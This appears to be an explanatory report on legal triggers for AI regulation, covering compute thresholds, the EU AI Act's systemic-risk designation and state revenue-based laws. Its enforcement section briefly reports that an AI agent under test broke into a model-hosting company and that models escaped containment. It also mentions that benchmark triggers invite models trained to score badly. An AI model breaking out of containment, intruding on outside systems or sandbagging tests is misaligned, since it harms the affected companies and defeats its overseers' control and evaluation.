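# Capability-based and risk-based triggers proposed to replace compute thresholds in AI regulation

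## Training compute as a trigger and the case for replacing it

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence apply only to some AI models and companies. Each law has a trigger, the fact or decision that brings a model or company under a legal duty. Triggers are also common outside AI. In the United States, the Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. In the European Union, an online platform with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks it creates for society. These thresholds spare smaller firms the extra paperwork and let regulators spend their limited staff time on larger ones.

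Since 2023, the usual trigger for AI regulation has been training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A compute threshold is a trigger set at a fixed amount of training compute. Many legislators and researchers have grown dissatisfied with compute thresholds and have proposed or adopted triggers based on what a model can do in tests, an authority's decision to designate it, the developer's revenue or spending, or the number of users. It is unclear whether these alternatives stay accurate for longer than compute thresholds or are only harder to verify and to enforce across borders.

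### What the number counts

An AI model consists largely of a vast set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model performs well on its data. The arithmetic this requires is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. FLOP counts total operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler calculated in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that pace, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 10,000 such chips for a year.

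Developers can calculate training compute in two ways. The hardware method uses C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that speed the chips reached. The architecture method uses only the design of the run, with C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 arises because processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and correcting the parameters during training takes about four more.

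*Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report on its own models, calculates their training compute under the European rules. One short training stage for an earlier model used 16 chips for 10,674 seconds, each at 30% of its peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, for a total of 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. Across all stages, the developer's largest model used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU limit. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A company this far below the limit can check its compliance with a few hours of simple arithmetic.

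### How 10^26 and 10^25 entered the law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, describe how they protected the parameters from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though the provider may try to rebut the presumption. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

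Neither text explains its number. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, made this a central complaint in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She found no justification in any policy for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. Heim and Koessler, who wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, offer a rationale after the fact, based on the models of mid-2024. The largest models had by then been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The European threshold therefore covered the leading models already on the market, probably including OpenAI's GPT-4, while the American threshold covered no officially reported model and would first apply to the next generation.

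That rationale ties each threshold to a date and gives no reason to think that danger begins at that amount of compute. Proposals for international agreements also show little consensus on where to set a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four would ban all training above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

### The case for compute as a first filter

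The case for compute thresholds starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting their data. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these relationships is imprecise and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They favour it mostly for practical reasons.

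A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and has to do so anyway for its budget, since a leading run ties up tens of thousands of chips. Regulators can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as guarding the model against theft, which a test of the finished model would trigger too late. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Compute also tracks cost, so university labs and start-ups mostly fall out of scope without a special exemption. On a rather optimistic estimate of 2024 chip rental prices, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and a run of 10^25 about $7 million.

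A company that evades a compute threshold by training with less compute ends up with a weaker model than it could have built using the same training method. If the trigger were based on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, a company might train its model to score badly on the test while keeping the ability that the test is supposed to detect.

Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a compute threshold should only oblige a company to notify the regulator and examine its model, and that the results of that examination should decide what precautions it has to take. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly describes the purpose of thresholds as pre-selecting models for attention. Much of the disagreement with Hooker is about what thresholds are for. Hooker judges them by whether they reduce risk and expects them to fail, while Heim and Koessler ask only that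 they pick out the models worth examining. But a first filter can still fail by missing a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold, and most of the technical objections concern this kind of failure.

### What the count leaves out

Hooker first cites small models that outperform larger ones. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Better data, better training methods and new designs all contributed. However, these comparisons use model size, while the legal thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text can use as much compute as a large model trained on little, so the leaderboard somewhat overstates the case against FLOP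 thresholds. It still shows that the relationship between a model's inputs and its performance is changing quickly.

Distillation is a more direct route below a threshold. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with less compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training runs, described this problem in 2025 with policy writers from Google DeepMind, a developer that such rules cover. Their example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Making a distilled model takes three computations: training the teacher, running it to produce the outputs, and training the student. Rules typically count only the student's training. The EU Act also counts the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model,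 but the Biden order did not. The difference can matter, since synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4.

Since 2024, reasoning training has weakened the case for compute thresholds more than any other development. It can raise a model's capabilities sharply with little extra compute, so a rule that counts all FLOP equally will miss the jump. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then shape it in later stages, together called post-training. Reasoning training is a post-training stage in which the model works through problems at length and the training process reinforces successful attempts. OpenAI's o1 probably started from the same base model as its GPT-4o. It scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% against 50% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimated that the extra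 training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and judged that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only pre-training compute is now outdated. They gave it because fine-tuning usually took only around 1% as much compute. They also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. By 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

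A model also uses compute each time it answers. If it reasons for longer, or generates many answers and selects the best, its performance can improve with no change in its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole threshold approach, since a user with enough chips could raise a model from below the threshold to the level of those above it. Counting answer-time compute toward the threshold would be difficult because the amount depends on how people use the model, which a developer cannot know in advance. However, the gains from answer-time compute tend to level off, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute per answer might be unable to use most of it. Software tools also add abilities that no FLOP count includes. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model a far more capable programmer by connecting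 it to files, databases and other programs.

Some of the remaining gaps concern how compute is counted. In a "mixture of experts" model, only part of the model processes each token, and Hooker observed in 2024 that no rule specified whether to count the whole model or the active part. Hooker recommended counting the whole model, while *Thomson* uses the active part in its calculation for the EU. Clearer instructions can settle this, but they help less with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. One company may pre-train such a model, a second continue the training and a third adapt the result, and nobody has to track the total compute. The last company's own compute will usually be far below any threshold, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

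### Two ways for a fixed number to age

A compute threshold fixed in law can become both too broad and too narrow. It covers more models as companies spend more on training, including many that are no longer exceptional, while better methods produce models below the threshold that have the abilities legislators were worried about.

The first drift comes from the growth of training runs. Compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, the leaders go from the European threshold to the American one in about 17 months. Smaller companies follow as prices fall. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If rental prices fall accordingly, the run that Heim and Koessler priced at $70 million in 2024 would cost roughly $32 million in 2026.

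Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) turned such trends into a forecast. It combined projections of spending, chip performance and the length of training runs with the historical spread of compute across models, then counted the simulated models above each threshold. The middle scenario gives about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure ranges from about 10 if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms, and the 2030 figure from 61 to 528. Variants built on the same large run count as one model, so a law that covered every variant would apply to more models. For the European threshold of 10^25, the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028.

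Public counts so far are well below this forecast. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In a later summary, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest training run it knows of. Three models is far below 30, but this is a weak test of the forecast, because the list stops well before 2027 and companies have become secretive. The list gives no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, only a judgement that they probably passed 10^25, and another 22 models may or may not have passed it. Where Epoch AI has to infer compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The shift to post-training smaller models may also have slowed the growth in the number of models above 10^26. Outsiders can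 no longer say with confidence which models are above a compute threshold, though its main advantage was supposed to be that anyone could check which models exceed it.

The second drift is easier to calculate. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 after 1 / log10(r) years. With r = 3, a common estimate in earlier studies, this takes 2.1 years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gathers three sources with estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year.

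Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho in February 2026, reviews the literature and estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year with post-training included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the central rate, a tenfold reduction takes one year instead of 2.1, and at the ends of Ho's range it takes 3.3 years or seven months. If the central rate held throughout, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP could be achieved by a run the size of *Thomson*'s in about two years and four months.

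*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, gives a still higher estimate. For each of a series of ability levels, it tracks over time which model reached that level with the least training compute. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that a few inefficient models, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result, because when the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed, the next one makes progress look faster than it was. This seems a valid criticism of how the essay measures algorithmic progress, but it matters less for a regulator, because a threshold fails as soon as a model trained with less compute matches the dangerous one, even if the dangerous one was inefficient.

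All these rates are open to doubt, because the published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and rest on limited data. Ho suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better data, including distillation, which requires a stronger model to exist first. Some improvements also work better in large runs than in small ones, so the compute needed for a given ability may not fall as evenly as the formula implies. Even at the slow end of Ho's range, though, it would fall from the American threshold to the European one in little over three years, which is short compared with how long statutes usually last.

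The natural response is to revise the threshold periodically. The EU Act empowers the Commission to amend its threshold, and the American order required the Secretary of Commerce to keep its conditions up to date. But it is hard to decide whether to raise or lower a threshold. As efficiency rises, the threshold has to fall to keep covering the same abilities. Yet rising efficiency and cheaper chips also bring more small developers within reach of any given level of ability, and the burden on them is a reason to raise it. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models then being released, along with an index of several measures in place of compute alone. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Hooker's employer, Cohere, also calls for moving thresholds. Cohere had a commercial interest in where the threshold was set, but Heim and Koessler also expect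 that thresholds will need regular updating.

### Four kinds of threshold and four questions

California's bill SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give false reassurance when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That month he asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of how the state should proceed. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts possible thresholds by what they measure.

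| Kind | Measure in AI | Precedent in other law | View of Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Head count, revenue | Employers with at most 10 staff need not keep certain injury logs | Generally undesirable |
| Cost | Training compute, money spent on training | Permits for plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Not to be used alone; at most a first filter |
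| Model | Test results, such as skill at finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Promising, but nobody has settled which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | 45 million monthly users under the EU's Digital Services Act | Promising, but developers of open models may not know the figure |

They object to developer-level thresholds because a small company can make a very influential model, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek did, while a revenue or staffing test may cover a large company from another industry that is only trying AI out. Their general advice is to match the threshold to the purpose of the law. A rule meant to spare start-ups can reasonably be based on company size, and a rule against misuse should be based on what the model can do.

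A trigger that suits its purpose can still be unworkable. Triggers also differ in how well they age and in how early anyone can tell whether they have been met. A legislature can update a number, but Bommasani and colleagues also want a way to replace the measure itself when it stops tracking anything useful. A figure for training compute is available before training, test results only once there is a model to test, and the number of users only after release. A developer that learns after release that it was covered all along cannot go back and change how it handled its training data.

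A trigger's usefulness depends partly on who can check it. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI rules in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, and widespread "null compliance" followed. Experts disagree about whether compute or capability is easier to verify. Heim and Koessler favour compute, since a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses. Bommasani and colleagues answer that outsiders can rerun a capability test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring a developer's machines. The answer in a given case probably depends on who owns the computers and the model. A company that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to confirm its figures, and an outsider can rerun a test only with access to the model.

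A company can sometimes game a compute threshold with a small adjustment. The American order set a limit of 10^23 for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Hooker pointed out that a developer could keep such data just under half of the total and so fall under the general limit of 10^26, a thousand times higher, while the model kept much of its biological ability.

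## The European Union's designation of models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses a capability test to decide which models pose systemic risk. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations is only evidence that a model probably meets the test. A developer can dispute that evidence, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can designate a model trained with far less compute. People often describe the Act as compute-based because 10^25 is the only number in its main rule on these models, but the Act already combines a compute threshold with two of the proposed replacements, a capability test and official designation.

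### The test and the presumption

The rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a rough criterion, because the Commission decided that it could not list the tasks such a model must perform. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a smaller model is general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad.

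Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. The Commission is to evaluate whether a model has them using suitable technical tools, including benchmarks.

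This definition compares models with each other and does not mention any skill, test or score. A model meets it if it matches the most advanced models, whatever they can do, so the ability to help someone build a biological weapon is not enough on its own. The drafters assumed that serious danger comes from the most advanced models, and the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission states in its guidelines that the required level of ability will change over time.

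The 10^25 threshold appears only in the second paragraph of Article 51, as a presumption. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the Act took effect, and that benchmarks should supplement the threshold. In practice, a company whose model exceeds the threshold has to show that the model is not among the most advanced, while the Commission has to make the case for including a model that falls below it.

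The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold, and to add benchmarks, when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does so through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that the statute empowers it to write. Until a delegated act names a benchmark, the Commission considers a company obliged to notify it only if the company's model passes 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, or if the company modifies another developer's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original training compute. Yet Article 52, read literally, requires notification of any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute it took. For notification, at least, the Commission has replaced the capability test with compute, which the Act treats only as evidence of those capabilities.

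### Notification and the developer's reply

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins, so a company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would report it before there was a model to test. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the company has to keep counting compute through later training, which may take the total over the threshold.

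In its notification, the company reports the compute to two significant figures and explains how it estimated it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a company could in good faith estimate 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, below the 10^25 threshold, for a run that took 1.1 × 10^25.

The company may send a rebuttal with its notification. It can argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark scores, or forecast scores if training has not finished. The Commission also advises the company to describe the model's design, its data and the tools it will use. The Commission then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a rebuttal is easier at 1.2 × 10^25 than at 10^26. Before rejecting a rebuttal, it must send the company a draft decision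 and hear its reply.

This requires a company to persuade a regulator that its expensive new model will be less capable than the leading models. Developers that advertise a model as one of the best in the world can hardly argue that, so the procedure is probably most useful to companies that trained a model inefficiently or for a narrow purpose.

A company can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for this argument, since a model that needs safeguards still has risks to manage. It is hard to see what argument would succeed. A company might argue that very few people will use the model, but the Commission could treat a restricted release as a safeguard too.

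The starting date of the duties depends on how the model came to be covered.

| Event | Effect on the company's duties |
|---|---|
| The model passes 10^25 FLOP | Duties begin at once, and a rebuttal does not suspend them |
| The Commission rejects the rebuttal | Duties continue, counted from the date the model first met the condition |
| The Commission accepts the rebuttal | Duties end when the company learns of the decision |
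| The Commission designates a model whose developer failed to notify it | Duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the company may face a fine |
| The Commission designates a model for equivalent capabilities or impact | Duties begin when the company learns of the decision |

Even after the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the company must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for instance because further training makes the model much more capable. The Commission can also designate the same model later through the separate procedure for models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

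### Designation without the presumption

For a model below 10^25, the Commission has to rely on that separate procedure. Annex XIII lists seven criteria that it must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
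- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- reach among business users
- the number of registered end-users

The annex does not weight its criteria or set a minimum score. The first three describe what went into the model, and a distilled model looks unremarkable on those. The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations is the most likely to identify such a model, but it requires someone to test the model.

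The Commission can start a designation itself or respond to a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. Under Article 90, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets either condition in Article 51. An alert must give reasons, and Article 18 of the panel's implementing regulation (2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to vote for it. According to Recital 163, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel cannot designate a model, and the Commission does not have to act on an alert.

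According to Recital 113, these alerts are meant to make the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, aware of models it may need to classify. The alerts matter most for models below the threshold, which companies have no duty to report. The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, but the panel's members took up their posts only in June 2026, so for about the first ten months the Commission had to find any such models without them.

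The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation decision. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since that decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer can ask again six months later.

Under Article 52, a provider can later ask the Commission to reassess a model's systemic-risk status only if the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII. A company whose model is presumed to have systemic risk because of its training compute can contest this when it notifies the Commission, but the Act provides no express way to do so later. That is odd under a test that compares models with the current leaders. Training runs grow so quickly that a model at the frontier when its developer notified it may be well behind two years later and still be formally classified as having systemic risk.

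### The search for a measure of capability

From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, ran an international pool of experts to develop practical methods for deciding which models are general-purpose and which might pose systemic risk. The work produced six reports, including one on training compute thresholds and another proposing a framework for categorising general-purpose models. A further study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), considers how widely people use a model. It carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

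The Commission drew on this work for its guidelines but did not adopt a capability score. It kept compute as the main criterion for whether a model is general-purpose, and wrote that it might use benchmarks for this "in the future, if deemed appropriate". It also promised to keep looking for measures that smaller companies could apply with relative ease. It acknowledged as an obstacle that outside evaluation was still a developing field and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent.

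To write a benchmark rule, the Commission would also have to settle questions that Article 3(64) leaves open. It would need to choose the tests and decide how to combine a high score in programming with a low one in biology. It would also need to say how many models count as "the most advanced" and how close a model must come to count as matching them. Until it does, companies and regulators have no agreed way to measure capability as the law defines it.

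### A distilled model below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, using the outputs of a larger teacher model, and it performs as well as the previous year's best model. It generates text and its training compute is 30 times the 10^23 FLOP threshold, so it is general-purpose. Whether it also exceeds 10^25 FLOP depends on which compute the company has to count.

The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute the teacher used to write training text, even text the company later discarded, unless the text is publicly accessible. Counting this compute can change the result. If a student with P parameters trains on D tokens, all written by a teacher with T parameters, training takes about 6 × P × D operations. If the teacher produced k tokens for every one the company kept, writing the text takes about 2 × T × k ×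 D operations. The factor is 2 instead of 6 because writing text doesn't update the teacher's parameters.

If the student's own training took 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, the total passes 10^25 once k × T / P exceeds 7. If the company keeps every sample, the teacher must therefore be more than seven times the student's size. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. At that rate of selection, even a teacher somewhat smaller than the student pushes the total past 10^25. If the teacher wrote only a quarter of the training text, k × T / P has to exceed 28.

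A developer can therefore stay below the threshold by using a smaller teacher or less synthetic text. It could also publish the text, since the compute used to generate public data does not count. In another kind of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next words in existing text. The guidelines do not expressly cover the teacher's compute in that case, though their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities.

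Who made the teacher also matters, because the Commission treats further development by the same company after the main pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. It mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a company distils its own systemic-risk model, the student might therefore share the teacher's classification. That reading does not extend to a student trained from scratch on a competitor's outputs.

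If the total stays below 10^25 and the teacher model belongs to someone else, the company has no duty to notify. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would have to show capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and this one only equals last year's. The Commission would have to argue how far behind the leaders a model can be and still "match" them. The Court of Justice of the EU, which alone can interpret the Act with authority, would eventually settle the question. On a strict reading, the model falls outside the systemic-risk category unless its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models.

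Last year's best model probably passed 10^25 and remains covered. Two models with the same abilities, and presumably similar potential for harm, would have different legal duties because one took less compute to train. The capability test should prevent this, but it doesn't do so reliably because it compares models with the current leaders. If last year's leader could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the distilled copy can do the same this year.

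### A specialised model above the threshold

A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on scientific data might have weak abilities outside its field. If it forecasts the weather and cannot produce language, images or video, it does not meet the rough criterion for general-purpose models, so the systemic-risk rules do not apply, however much compute was used to train it. The Commission's examples of models outside the general-purpose category include models for forecasting weather, playing chess and transcribing speech.

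In the harder version, the model answers questions in text and is excellent at chemistry but poor at most other things. The company first has to decide for itself whether the model is general-purpose. If it decides that the model is not, it notifies nobody. If the Commission later disagrees, it can designate the model for failure to notify, with backdated duties and a possible fine. A cautious company would notify the Commission and attach a rebuttal citing the model's weak scores on general benchmarks. At twice the compute threshold, the rebuttal would have a reasonable chance of success, but the company would have to carry out all the duties until the Commission answered.

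The rebuttal might still fail if the model is as good at chemistry as the most advanced general models. Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities" without specifying whether the comparison covers overall ability or ability in any single field. Annex XIII mentions separate thresholds for each kind of input and output, which suggests that the Commission can look at one field alone. But the annex governs designation, so it is only an indirect guide to the test that a rebuttal has to address.

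The gap is more serious for a model too specialised to count as general-purpose. The Commission cannot designate such a model, because Annex XIII also covers only general-purpose models. A narrow model for designing dangerous proteins could therefore fall outside the systemic-risk rules however much compute was used to train it. Under the Biden order's separate threshold for biological models, the developer would at least have had to report a large one.

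### Enforcement up to December 2026

The official text of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. The threshold did not change in its first two years, although both trends that could justify a change were strong. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 would have taken about 10^23 by the summer of 2026 at Anson Ho's central estimate of the rate of progress, or about 10^24 at the older, slower rate.

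These figures seem to support a lower threshold, but the Act's relative test favors raising it, because a model now needs much more than 10^25 FLOP to compete with the leading models and the presumption is meant to identify "the most advanced" ones. A higher threshold would exclude more mediocre models, but also more models with the abilities that worried legislators in 2024. The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, but does not specify whether identifying the most advanced models takes priority over covering all models with those abilities.

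It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold or accepted any rebuttal. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but no such list appears to be public. Even a complete list would leave some doubt, because it would omit both models whose developers won a rebuttal and models whose developers never notified the Commission. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions no qualified alert. The panel was still working out the scope of its first projects.

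Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures or a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover foreign companies that offer models in the EU. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reports more than 30 recipients, but the Commission has not published a full list.

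The requests followed a summer of serious incidents. In July an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In the autumn the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, some from the scientific panel, about every case in which a model had escaped containment. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not gone beyond requests for information. In November a group of civil society organisations urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

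The incidents also drew attention to the question of when the trigger takes effect. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The commentary on Huxiu argues that duties such as adversarial testing and incident reporting depend on a model being on the market, which would leave a large gap.

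The Commission's guidelines point towards wider coverage. They treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main pre-training run and can require notification before training ends. They also treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. But the guidelines do not bind companies, and they may not cover a model that its developer is only testing. If the narrower reading is right, a dangerous ability can appear and cause damage before the capability test has any legal effect.

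### Who does the testing

For a developer well below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the legal uncertainty is tolerable. It cannot rule out designation, but its duties would start only when the Commission notified it of the decision, so it would not be fined for failing to predict it. Companies near the threshold, or with a specialised model above it, face more risk, because a wrong judgement can leave them in breach from an earlier date. In return for this uncertainty, the Commission can respond to a model that a compute threshold would miss, without waiting for legislators to amend the Act.

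To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission has to find it, obtain access and compare it with the best current models. The presumption takes the Commission little work, because companies calculate their own training compute and bear the burden of rebutting the presumption. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 would mean roughly three to eight models per staff member, not counting any below the threshold.

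The AI Office has been expanding this capacity. It appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and, in a *Call for participants* for a workshop, sought expert advice on evaluating models with systemic risk. It also published a report on *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The organisations behind the November letter still think the system relies too much on what companies report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute as well as test results, which suggests they do not consider the compute figure reliable just because it is simple.

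The Commission could shift some of the work to developers by adopting a delegated act that lists benchmarks and the scores that count as high-impact. Developers would then have to test their own models and report those that reached the scores, including distilled models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. They would also have a reason to score badly, which is the weakness Heim and Koessler saw in benchmark triggers. The Commission would therefore still need its own evaluators to find out which developers had deliberately done so.

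## Company revenue in the California, New York and Illinois laws

Under laws in California, New York and Illinois, a company's duties depend on the training compute of its models and its revenue in the previous year. Both figures come from the company's own records, so these triggers need no evaluators. California's SB 53 came first. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

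Revenue is an entity-based trigger, meaning it depends on the company rather than on any one model. None of the three states uses it alone. Their laws impose duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold, and heavier duties on those whose revenue also exceeds one.

### California's two steps

California's code, as reproduced by CounselStack, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so it can have duties before there is a model to test.

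A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Revenue counts whether or not it comes from AI.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the duties at each step.

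| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each newly released model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
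| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of the risk assessments for each newly released model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers | No | Yes |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face this fine.

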